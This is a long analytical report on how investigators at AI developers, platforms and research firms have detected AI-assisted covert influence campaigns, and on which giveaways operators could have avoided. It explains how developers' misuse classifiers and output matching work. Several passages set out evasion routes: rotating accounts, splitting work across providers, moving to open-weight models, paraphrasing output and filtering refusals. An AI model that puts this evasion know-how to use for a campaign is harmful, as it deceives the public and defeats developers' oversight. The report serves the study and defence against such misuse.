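# How AI-assisted influence operations have been detected, and how far detection depended on operators' mistakes

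## Covert influence campaigns and the people who look for them

An influence operation, or campaign, is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, advertising firms, political parties and movements in exile run them. Since 2023 many of these groups have used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that sell access to those models now regularly publish reports on customers they caught doing this.

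Most of those customers achieved little. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described nine campaigns in its threat report of September 2026 and found that most of their content drew little or no engagement from real people. Some of the work was also sloppy. A Russian-run think tank that posed as Israeli credited research on migration policy to an Australian professor of food science, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*.

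The published cases include only campaigns that somebody caught. Nobody knows how many went undetected, so these cases alone cannot give a catch rate, meaning the share of campaigns of a given kind that anyone detects. Whether the exposure of small, careless campaigns shows that investigators would also catch a careful one depends on what gave each campaign away and whether the people running it could have avoided leaving that evidence.

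Definitions differ slightly. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) treats concealment of the actors' identity or intentions as part of what makes an operation covert. Anthropic says only that influence operations "typically" conceal their origin, so its definition can include state broadcasters that hide less.

### The stages of a campaign

The operator is the person, team or AI system that runs a campaign day to day. Operators have to plan, produce content, create accounts to post it from, get people to see it and, usually, report to whoever is paying.

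A language model can help plan a campaign, though it sometimes refuses. A ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement asked for a multi-part plan to denigrate Sanae Takaichi, then the incoming prime minister of Japan, partly by fanning anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but hashtags attacking her and complaining about the tariffs still appeared on a Japanese artists' forum, as Lyngaas (2026) reported in *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official's use of ChatGPT*. In another case, Anthropic traced an account to an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, which had used Claude to build a system for targeting voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies from census and electoral data.

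Influence operations often use AI to produce content. In the Chinese operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review", operators generated comments in English, Chinese and Urdu, and then replies to their own posts, according to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). A French advertising agency, LKM Company, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages across some 70 fake news sites. Anthropic found that the agency used Claude to rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the site of the fake Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute, 34 were copies of real academics' work. Its operators instead used ChatGPT for the social media posts that advertised the site, and to remove wording that might mark them as Russian speakers.

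Operators also need fake people to voice these opinions, so they use language models to write biographies and image generators to make faces. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an actor who posed as US-based Chinese students, mothers, clerks and investors. The Malaysian platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, each with a "warm-up" period in which it behaved like an ordinary user before joining the campaign.

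Models seem to help least with distribution. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), investigators compared posts that one operation had generated in the same batch and found that some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. They attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them. A model can also draft the email that pitches an article, but an editor still has to accept it. An Iranian operation used ChatGPT to write such pitches while placing nearly 100 articles under seven invented bylines, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

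Influence operators also use AI to write reports for the people who pay them, and this use gets less attention than it deserves. The people behind Sneer Review had ChatGPT write a performance review that described how they had set up and run the operation, and OpenAI found that the network's online behaviour closely matched it. The Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used AI mainly for internal reports, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. Such documents are very good evidence of how a campaign works, but they are unreliable about what it achieved because the people writing them want to impress a boss. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved.

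### Who is watching

An AI developer, a company that trains a model and serves it to users, can see those users' prompts and outputs. Only the developer can therefore watch a campaign while its operators are still drafting it. Anthropic says that it loses this visibility once an operation goes live, and then relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting.

A developer can also monitor only its own customers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no developer sees how people use it. OpenAI's investigators concluded that the Chinese law enforcement effort relied partly on models running on the operators' own machines. The user's status reports suggested that colleagues had launched the campaign against Takaichi without ChatGPT.

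Social platforms can see the account behind a post, including technical data about where and how its owner connects. For example, "Ervin B. Hoskins" presented himself as an American freelance writer, but X's transparency information showed a connection through a West Asian version of its Android app, and Instagram's placed the account in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). Platforms can also act on a large scale. Steinfeld, in *Russland unter Verdacht*, reported that X had suspended more than 13,000 accounts by mid-October 2026 over suspected Russian, Iranian and Chinese campaigns. However, platforms cannot see the prompt that produced a post or what the same people are doing on a competitor's site.

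Outside researchers and journalists work from public material and what their sources tell them, but they have the advantage of being able to follow a campaign from one site to the next. They often look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together while misrepresenting who they are. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the monitoring company Cyabra examined about 168,000 accounts discussing six election campaigns and classified roughly 19,300 as fake or coordinated, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). Its signals included simultaneous posting and identical talking points. Real enthusiasts can produce some of the same patterns, and Cyabra's vice president acknowledged that genuine users also automate their accounts, so the total is best read as an estimate.

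These researchers also depend on platforms for data. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication scholar in Singapore, called that reliance "problematic" in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*.

Governments have powers that other investigators lack. Intelligence services can intercept communications, and courts can compel companies to hand over records. But outsiders often cannot check what governments find. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) relays a New York Times account of US intelligence assessments about new Russian operations, but the assessments are classified. Governments also may not keep looking. Washington scaled back its election protection teams in 2025, CNA noted, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta set up election units of their own.

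### Noticing, attributing and stopping

A company that announces it has "disrupted" an operation may be claiming up to three separate achievements: detecting the campaign, identifying who was behind it, and stopping it.

Anthropic's case from the Central African Republic shows the difference between finding an influence operation, identifying who is responsible and stopping it. The lead, the first sign that makes an investigator look, was a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Attribution, the finding of who is responsible, came when Anthropic reviewed its own records and linked the user to Politology, an influence branch of the Wagner organisation that Russian foreign intelligence is thought to have taken over. Anthropic then removed the user's Claude account, but this could not take the user's main outlet, a radio station in Bangui, off the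 air.

Investigators often complete one of these steps without the next. Cyabra noticed the midterm networks but could not say where they came from. Anthropic attributed the 70 fake news sites to a contractor, LKM Company, but could not confirm which customers had paid for the articles.

Stopping a campaign for good may be the hardest part. OpenAI described the Russian operation "Stop News" in October 2024 and a year later found it generating content again, making some of its videos with other companies' tools (OpenAI, *Operation “Stop News”*, 2025). During the midterms, X took down the original posts of two videos that smeared Senate candidates, but copies stayed online, some with hundreds of shares (Swenson, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, 2026).

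### Avoidable mistakes and operating traces

Tradecraft is the practices operators use to hide their identity and their links to each other. It can fail in two different ways, and most of what researchers can infer about careful campaigns from exposed ones depends on which kind of failure occurred.

An avoidable mistake is a trace that the operator could have removed without harming the campaign. One article on the Burke Institute's site called Germany's "traffic-light" governing coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. A competent proofreader would have caught the error.

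Running a campaign leaves an operating trace, which the operator can reduce only by giving up reach, speed or convenience. LKM Company ran its 70 news sites on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment, which let Anthropic connect them all to one account. The company could have hosted and maintained each site separately, but it would then have had 70 systems to look after and would probably have published fewer articles.

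Some traces are harder to classify as avoidable or unavoidable. Having ChatGPT write the team's performance review seems careless, but it also saves hours of work. Whether it was an avoidable mistake depends on how much more work the alternative would have taken, and an open-weight model that can write an adequate report makes the alternative easy. As tools improve, traces that were once hard to avoid can therefore become avoidable mistakes.

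### The Breakout Scale

In most of their reports, the companies also grade how far a campaign got. They usually use the six-category scale from *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), which the Brookings Institution published while Ben Nimmo was head of investigations at the analysis firm Graphika. He is now a principal investigator at OpenAI. The categories are based on whether a message spreads beyond the community and the platform where the operators posted it.

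| Category | How far the message spreads | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter operation of 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and died within hours |
| Two | Several platforms without breaking out, or several communities on one platform | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
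| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press picked it up |
| Four | Mainstream media | An Iranian fake website whose false story about Qatar's World Cup Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | Donald Trump's 2016 claim, which the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted, that Google was hiding bad news about Hillary Clinton |
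| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The Russian hack and leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chair resigned |

The scale measures spread, which researchers can observe, because Nimmo did not think they could measure changes of opinion while a campaign was running. A rating applies to one moment, and an operation's rating can rise and later fall.

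He observed in passing that investigators very seldom find an operation at its start, and that few operations stay in Category Three for long, because a story that spreads that widely tends to attract technology reporters. A campaign that wants to persuade a few hundred officials does not need to spread that widely. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the scale suits operations that seek to go viral better than it suits others.

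### Public reporting since 2023

Scattered cases came to light in 2023. OpenAI's first long report on influence operations followed in May 2024 and covered five: two from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one by the Israeli firm Stoic. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported that all five used AI to some degree but none used it exclusively. Researchers and officials already knew of many of the actors, so the report is weaker evidence of a new ability to detect such operations than it may have seemed.

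More reports followed every few months. In June 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted ten malicious operations in three months, four of them probably Chinese, though the ten included scams as well as influence work. Anthropic's first threat report described a single network that sold influence to clients. In February 2026 OpenAI described the Chinese law enforcement effort, which appeared to involve hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, covered two more clusters of accounts, also probably from China.

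Disclosures became more frequent in the autumn. OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute on 25 August, and Anthropic published its nine cases in September. On 8 October OpenAI reported the Iranian bylines and a Russian operation, "Dark Clark", which had set up a research centre in Latin America and staffed it with local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Dark Clark was the first campaign OpenAI had placed in Category Five. According to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*, the company had by then studied 30 influence operations since early 2024.

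Around the midterms of 3 November, outside researchers did much of the public reporting. Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from accounts in their own circles. Another firm, Alethea, tracked the long-running Russian operation Doppelgänger across more than 150,000 posts. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that other attempts might have gone unnoticed and investigators might catch some only much later.

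## What AI developers find in their users' accounts

Investigators at an AI developer start from a first sign of an operation, look for other accounts belonging to the same people, read the prompts, search the internet for the output and then ban the users. Developers have published a good deal about most of these steps, but they are vaguest about the first sign, which is the best guide to whether a more careful operator would have escaped detection.

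### From a first sign to a ban

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that planning a campaign, choosing its targets and writing its material all produce signals that the company has trained its systems to detect. These systems are classifiers, programs that read a conversation and estimate whether it belongs to some category, such as political manipulation. Seven of the nine influence cases began with Anthropic's own detections or investigations, and the other two with outside tips. It is unclear how many of the seven began with automatic detection, because "internal investigations", the phrase Anthropic uses for its Iranian, Emirati and Bangladeshi cases, could cover anything from an automatic alert to an analyst's hunch.

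OpenAI is a little more specific about how it found Sneer Review, the Chinese operation whose members had ChatGPT write their performance review. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company detected accounts generating social media posts in bulk, and that investigators came across the review only afterwards. Filling comment sections with a model's help requires generating many comments, so OpenAI caught Sneer Review through activity the operation needed, rather than through a mistake.

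The exposure of the Burke Institute, the fake Israeli think tank, also began with AI-generated social media posts, Avcıoğlu reported in *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’* (2026). According to Censor.NET's *OpenAI has blocked Russian network that was using ChatGPT to spread disinformation*, the operators had used ChatGPT to write those posts, which helped investigators uncover the rest of the operation.

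Once investigators have one suspicious account, they look for others like it. In a 2025 case that mixed influence work with intelligence gathering, OpenAI noted that the users wrote their prompts in Chinese and mostly worked during office hours in mainland China. In another case, the users drafted emails from a consulting company in Hong Kong but prompted ChatGPT in the simplified characters of the mainland, whereas people in Hong Kong typically write in traditional characters. Operators can hide such habits by working at night or prompting in a foreign language, but many of these users were asking ChatGPT for English text and may have found it difficult to write their prompts in English.

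Keeping accounts technically separate does not always prevent detection. Anthropic linked a group of users to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The users shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordination, but their workspaces all followed the same playbook.

The prompts show investigators what a campaign is trying to hide, because the operators have to explain it to the model. A Kenyan operator told Claude to make batches of exactly 50 tweets look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. The Chinese users behind the campaign that OpenAI named "Tech and Tariffs" asked for cartoons that showed Donald Trump and left out Xi Jinping. A reader on X sees only the finished tweet or cartoon, while the developer can also see the request to disguise it. Operators could disguise the content themselves, but they would lose much of the speed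 that made the model attractive.

Investigators then search public posts for text that their own model produced. In "Fish Food", a case linked to the Russian network Rybar, one user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. In another case, "Sneer Review", investigators counted 220 generated comments about a Pakistani activist, and the TikTok video they were meant for showed 199 comments. OpenAI concluded that its model had probably written most of the apparent audience reaction.

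A developer can compare a post with its own model's records, so it does not need to recognise machine-written text by its style. In Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, Naushad UzZaman, a co-founder of the firm Blackbird.AI, said that no reliable detector of such text existed or was likely to. Comparing posts with records works best when operators paste the output unchanged. Rewriting every comment would defeat a search for exact matches, but it would also take up much of the time the operators had saved by using the model.

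Finally, developers ban the accounts and share indicators, technical details such as domain names and account handles that let another company find the same people. Banned users often try to return. OpenAI removed accounts connected to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines that had generated thousands of comments about domestic politics, and believes, based on technical and behavioural signs, that the same people then tried several times to come back. Anthropic also builds new detections around how a banned operator worked, which is harder to change than an email address.

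### Office work in a monitored tool

Investigators who read an operator's prompts often find the campaign's administrative documents among them. The performance review in the Sneer Review operation covered timelines, target platforms and account maintenance, including basic instructions to log into each account and verify its activity. The operators used the same group of accounts to generate an essay on how members of China's public security organisations should cultivate self-discipline and follow Xi's teachings on the rule of law. One user claimed in a prompt to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI could not verify this.

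The operators could have avoided all of this, since they did not need an American chatbot to write an essay on self-discipline. They would probably have lost the accounts anyway, because OpenAI would still have had the bulk comments and the matching posts on TikTok and X. But OpenAI would have learned less about how the team worked and had less reason to suspect that a government office was involved.

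In February 2026, OpenAI exposed a user tied to Chinese law enforcement who had used ChatGPT "like a diary", as Lyngaas put it, to edit regular status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models, so investigators had no outputs to search for and had to look for events that matched the user's descriptions.

In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to work on a six-part plan against Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. About two weeks later the user returned with a status report that covered five of the parts and listed hashtags the operation claimed to have launched. One was a rare Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont", which investigators found in use from late October on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the artists' forum Pixiv.

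One of the user's other reports mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal information. The same words were the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to the Spamouflage network in 2024. Another report described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a dissident who was still alive. In 2023, Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on a false rumour of his death. The user also described fake accounts on the social network Bluesky that posed as leading dissidents. Investigators found five accounts there that imitated the commentator Hui Bo, all created on the same day in December 2024.

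These matches make the reports more believable, though they do not prove every claim in them. The user referred to more than 100 tactics and to 300 operators in one province, with equivalent teams elsewhere. OpenAI says it can neither prove nor disprove all of this, because only platforms would have some of the evidence and some of the activity took place offline.

Writing these reports in ChatGPT was a large and avoidable mistake. According to the user, teams in the same province had already experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese open-weight models that could surely have polished a status report in Chinese. If the user had used them for both the reports and the planning, OpenAI would have found nothing in its own records.

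Investigators elsewhere had already seen parts of the effort without the diary. Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement in 2023, and by the user's own count, platforms removed almost 200 of the accounts attacking Takaichi within days. The diary connected those parts and gave an idea of how many people were behind them, which is much harder to learn from the posts alone.

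The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI described in June 2026 fall in between. In "Data Center Bandwagon", users generated comments and images that blamed data centres for rising American electricity bills. OpenAI thinks these users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They also asked ChatGPT to generate and edit work reports. One report, which covered Facebook in detail, recommended building trustworthy personas around daily life, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

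The team had thought carefully about what Facebook could see, but it entered its conclusions into ChatGPT, where OpenAI could read them. It also used ChatGPT to write code that automated logins, and to extract usernames and turn them into links for worksheets. The team could have used ordinary office software for the reports and worksheets. The comments and images were unavoidable traces as long as the team used ChatGPT to make them. So was its use of VPNs, which disguise where a user is connecting from, because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

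"Tech and Tariffs" also involved work reports, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for. One user called the accounts they ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with criticism. Others asked for risk assessments of protests, petitions and police incidents, in language that OpenAI associates with China's public security system.

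Operators commonly use ChatGPT to write about their own campaigns. Comm&Sense used it to write sales pitches stating that the company had created five TikTok channels to promote the Philippine president, and investigators later identified all five. The people promoting the Burke Institute regularly asked for performance summaries in Russian, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation*. The operators of Dark Clark, the Russian campaign in Latin America, mentioned the front organisation behind it in internal reports they generated with ChatGPT, CNA reported.

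OpenAI observed that using AI at every step had probably made suspected North Korean workers who applied for jobs under false identities more efficient, and had also increased their exposure. The same trade-off applies to influence operations, but it varies by task. For example, a campaign can stop using ChatGPT to write reports and still publish just as many comments.

### Names, recipients and a script

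In three of Anthropic's cases from September 2026, operators took care to hide from the outside world but revealed their identity or purpose to Claude.

Claude is not available in Iran, so the people behind three Iranian accounts connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. But in their conversations with Claude, they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles. One worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, a state body with cultural attachés abroad. Another was part of a propaganda office that ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad. Anthropic linked the third account to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory. Some of their documents carried the institution's branding in the footer. Anthropic checked these details against public sources and, for the official at Bina, against data from the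 account.

The users could easily have left out the names by writing plans for "the organisation" and adding the letterhead later. Hiding the work itself would have been much harder, because they had to describe the material they wanted from Claude. They wanted manuals based on "Jihad al-Tabyin", or explanatory jihad, a state doctrine that treats propaganda as a religious duty, and they generated messages in the official voice of a spokesman for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A more discreet team would therefore probably still have looked like Iranian state propagandists, though Anthropic might have struggled to identify which office employed them.

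In the Emirati case, a single user ran a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement. Anthropic found a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts, a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and files on 18 members of the European Parliament. The user also had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with restrictions that kept any mention of the United Arab Emirates out of both speeches.

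The user worked through a private platform where Claude played a persona called "Deadshot". A master doctrine file set out the persona's mission and named senior Emirati officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to UAE government officials.

The officials' names in the file were an avoidable mistake, because Claude could have written the same briefings for "the client". The mission statement is harder to do without. A language model has no access to earlier conversations unless software supplies them, so an operator who wants consistent work over hundreds of sessions has to resend the instructions each time, which gives the developer hundreds of copies of the same distinctive text. The user could have split the mission into small, unrelated requests, but would then have had to keep the campaign's five strands consistent by hand.

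Anthropic found similar files in other operations and thinks that operators increasingly rely on them instead of individual prompts. If so, developers may see more of the reasoning behind each campaign than they did when operators only asked for a batch of tweets.

One person in Gaibandha, a rural district of Bangladesh, ran a fake-news operation supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection, and used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to request material from Claude in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. The output was meant for livestreams aimed at rural supporters who could not read well, and the operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake."

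The operator could easily have avoided the mistake with the file name. Renaming the script takes seconds, and the comment about fake news served no purpose. Rotating accounts was more sensible, because it would have kept each account's output small. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which comes to about 100 batches, or three to four per account if the operator spread them evenly.

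All the batches had the same format, which Anthropic lists among the indicators for recognising the operation. A programmer could easily have varied the number of headlines, although the rest of the system, which turned the text into audio and video, may have depended on a fixed format. A one-person operation on this scale needs some automation, and automated requests tend to resemble each other. The regularity is therefore a trace of how the operation ran, but a fairly weak one, because a better script could have made it less obvious.

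### Investigators' own use of AI

Developers also use models to find the people who misuse them. OpenAI called AI a "force multiplier" for the investigators who produced its ten cases in the three months before June 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI said it builds tools to detect, investigate and expose influence operations. Anthropic feeds what it learns from each investigation, including new tactics, into its detection systems.

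It is hard to know how much difference these tools have made. When OpenAI mentioned AI tools in its first long report on influence operations, in 2024, Dark Reading asked exactly how the company used them and had received no answer by publication. The later statements include no figures for how many leads the tools produced or how many innocent users they flagged.

A model is most likely to help with the volume of reading, because no team of analysts could go through every conversation on a popular service. It can also summarise a suspect's prompts in a language the investigator does not speak. It is unclear whether a model can pick out a careful operator, whose individual requests look like those of any marketing agency. The Kenyan operator used the same workflow to promote retail brands, so the prompts of a real campaign can closely resemble ordinary commercial work.

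### What developers cannot see

A campaign can split its work among several companies' models, so that each developer sees only part of it. The user behind "No Bell", an operation that placed pro-Russian articles in African news outlets, asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. Another time, the user asked ChatGPT to modify an image that Gemini had apparently made, and OpenAI then found that image at the top of a Facebook page about Kenya. The Bangladeshi operator must also have used another company's model for pictures, since Claude could not generate them.

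Operators also switch AI providers. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reported that an operation Anthropic had exposed that year was linked to the same actor as "A2Z", which OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI made the connection by reading Anthropic's detailed public account. Without that account, each company might have treated its part as a separate and rather modest campaign.

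Open-weight models leave a larger gap, because the developer has no prompts to read and no account to ban. The Chinese law enforcement user's status reports described using such models for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing content. OpenAI could not confirm that teams had tried particular models, though it had earlier caught other users in China who wanted to use open-weight models to monitor social media and write phishing emails.

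Refusals can widen this gap. The attack on Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI learned this only because the user came back to have the report polished. If an operator responds to a refusal by switching permanently to a local model, the developer can no longer see what they do and cannot tell them from a customer who lost interest.

It is difficult to say how common fully local campaigns are, because developers cannot report a campaign that never used a hosted model unless a partner or a public source alerts them to it. But some operators with access to good local models still choose hosted ones. OpenAI found it ironic that the two campaigns of June 2026 had used American AI to generate their content about American AI, and said that it could not determine why. Perhaps the English was better, or perhaps the staff preferred ChatGPT. If they chose it for quality, that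 reason will weaken as open-weight models improve.

An AI developer loses sight of a campaign when it goes live, even if the campaign depends entirely on that developer's hosted model. Anthropic found videos matching the Bangladeshi output on several channels but could not identify all the channels that had published it. The company that built the Malaysian election platform had a dashboard showing millions of views and likes for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify those numbers. In the Emirati case, Anthropic had the full text of the testimony for the Human Rights Council but could not confirm that it had reached its intended audience.

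## Giveaways in the published text and images

Investigators outside the AI developers cannot read an operator's prompts, so they work from what the campaign publishes. Sometimes a close reading of a post is enough to show that something is wrong, because the operator has left in a message that the model addressed to them or a phrase that no native speaker would write.

### Refusals and leftover instructions

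In 2023, ChatGPT usually refused forbidden requests with a stock reply containing the words "as an AI language model". If an operator's software posts whatever ChatGPT returns, it posts these refusals too. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, used the refusals to find a network of Twitter bots (accounts controlled at least partly by software). They searched tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found the phrase in 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

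When Yang and Menczer checked 100 of those accounts by hand, they found that 76 probably belonged to people who were just sharing something ChatGPT had written. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. The researchers collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and named the group the fox8 botnet. The refusals gave them a lead, but they needed the shared links to separate the botnet from thousands of ordinary users.

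The refusals also partly revealed what the operator had asked for. Of 1,205 refusals that the researchers classified, 81% were replies to requests for harmful or hateful content, and 12% were replies to requests that ChatGPT could not carry out, such as browsing Twitter. The 81% figure overstates how hostile the botnet was, because ChatGPT refuses hostile requests more often than friendly ones. The bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency, so fox8 is a borderline case of an influence operation.

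OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reports that political operators also mistakenly published AI refusal messages on social media and their own websites. Quartz quoted one from "Bad Grammar", a Russian operation on Telegram, in which ChatGPT declined to play "a 57-year-old Jew named Ethan Goldstein". OpenAI cited the refusals as evidence that operators using AI were as error-prone as ever, but did not claim that the refusals had led it to the operations.

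The CopyCop network left even more giveaways. Its fake American, British and French news sites published real articles that a language model had rewritten. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), by the cybersecurity company Recorded Future, found more than 90 articles on one site that still included the instruction telling the model to take a conservative stance against Emmanuel Macron's liberal policies. An article in the fake "Miami Chronicle" ended with a note that the summary had a conservative tone, "as requested by the user". Some image files had Cyrillic names, which Recorded Future traced to headlines on the Russian site Gazeta.ru.

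These leftovers showed outsiders the prompts, which normally only a developer sees, but they did not expose the network. Researchers at Clemson University had already linked several of the sites to a known disinformation outlet, DCWeekly, and Recorded Future linked twelve of them to one another by their certificates, hosting and other technical features. By March 2024 the network had uploaded more than 19,000 articles. The Macron instruction appeared in roughly one in 200 of them, so someone who came across a single CopyCop article would probably have noticed nothing.

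By June 2024 Recorded Future was seeing fewer traces of AI on the sites, and interpreted this as an attempt to hide its use. But some traces remained. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) quotes a February 2025 article that includes the model's offer to rewrite the text as JSON, a data format, and its stated knowledge cutoff of January 2023.

By then the operators were very likely running uncensored versions of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, on their own servers, out of view of Western AI developers. The date in the article helped Recorded Future narrow the choice to two such versions, although the match was loose. The base model it had in mind has a cutoff of March 2023, and models can misstate their own cutoff. The company thinks the switch made slips more likely, because removing a model's safeguards can make it worse at following instructions.

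That disadvantage will probably shrink as open-weight models improve, and even with a sloppy model, operators need only a simple check on its output. Yang and Menczer pointed out in 2023 that a basic keyword filter would catch refusals before anyone saw them. Two years later, CopyCop's operators still had no reliable filter, though they had set up more than 300 websites in 2025 alone and reportedly had money from Russian military intelligence. They could probably have built one, but repeated exposure had not stopped them, so they may have seen little reason to bother.

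### The International Burke Institute

The operators of the International Burke Institute, the fake Israeli think tank, tried harder to hide, but they used ChatGPT to clean up only their social media posts. OpenAI found that they had not used its models for the articles on the Institute's website, where the "Svetofor coalition" appeared.

An operator had probably drafted that article in a Slavic language and machine-translated it, since neither a German nor an English speaker would use the Russian word. A similar slip appeared on Telegram, where a channel called "American Observer" promised readers "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". One of the operators had used ChatGPT to make that channel's profile picture and could have used it to correct the sentence too.

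Awkward language used to be a fairly reliable sign of a foreign operation, but it is becoming rarer wherever operators use a good model. OpenAI observed in May 2024 that all five operations in its report produced text with fewer language errors than their staff could have managed alone.

The copied articles were a different kind of giveaway, because their English was fine. They made up 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled, and some carried the wrong author's name. The Institute credited an article on the China–Pakistan Economic Corridor to someone at Nottingham, but Yunas Samad, an emeritus professor at Bradford, wrote it. The Institute also attributed an article on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist, but it was by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute, a real think tank. The site presented Howell as one of its experts and used a photograph of her from a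 2017 conference page.

Anyone could have discovered this by searching for a sentence or a face. An AI-text detector would have found nothing, because real academics had written the articles.

The copying was partly an avoidable mistake. The operators could have had a model paraphrase each article, which would have defeated a search for matching sentences. The false credits were harder to avoid. The Institute also listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and it needed well-known names to make its opinion seem important, especially as it was promoting its own "sovereignty index", which praised Russia and marked down Western countries. Invented scholars would have had no publications for a suspicious reader to look up, but real scholars can be asked whether they have ever heard of the Institute. The operators could remove that risk only by giving up most of the Institute's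 authority, so the false credits are closer to an operating trace than to a mistake.

OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the Institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not work out their connection to the operators in Russia. The lead came from the social media posts rather than from any of this evidence, although the posts reached few people.

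### Punctuation and pictures

Many internet users see the long dash, or em-dash, as a sign that ChatGPT wrote something. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) named a Chinese campaign after it, in a pun on the "nine-dash line" that marks China's claims in the South China Sea. The operators left the dashes in the posts they generated, which attacked Vietnam's environmental record, the Philippine president and Hong Kong's democracy activists.

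The campaign was named after the dashes, but its accounts had much clearer faults. They used stock photographs and default usernames, and they reused hashtags and videos from earlier Chinese operations. One operator generated comments attacking Hong Kong activists, then a reply praising the same activists, and posted them from two different accounts. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found and reported part of the network on X, which kept operating after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts.

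Em-dashes are also easy to remove. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a scam network had asked ChatGPT to leave them out or deleted them by hand.

Images can give an operator away, as copied text can. The fox8 bots posted selfies taken from Instagram and other sites, so the photos can be traced to their real owners. Generated faces can't be traced this way because they have no original. According to Anthropic, many of the commenting accounts that promoted LKM Company's fake news sites used such faces. The network linked to the People's Mojahedin, the exiled Iranian opposition movement, also animated its avatars, gave them Persian voices and made them look like average Iranians.

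### How automatic detectors work

Software that tries to recognise AI-written text mostly comes in two types. Statistical detectors use the fact that a language model writes by picking likely next words. Such a detector runs the text through a model of its own and asks how predictable each word was, given the words before it. For a text of n words, the simplest version computes the average log-probability:

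L = (1/n) × [log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)]

A high average word probability suggests that a machine wrote the text, because people choose unexpected words more often. More refined detectors compare the score with a benchmark. Fast-DetectGPT tests whether the text is more probable than similar alternatives. Binoculars uses two models and measures how unexpected the text is under one of them, relative to how unexpected each model's predictions are under the other. Statistical detectors often have trouble with short posts, which contain too few words for a reliable average.

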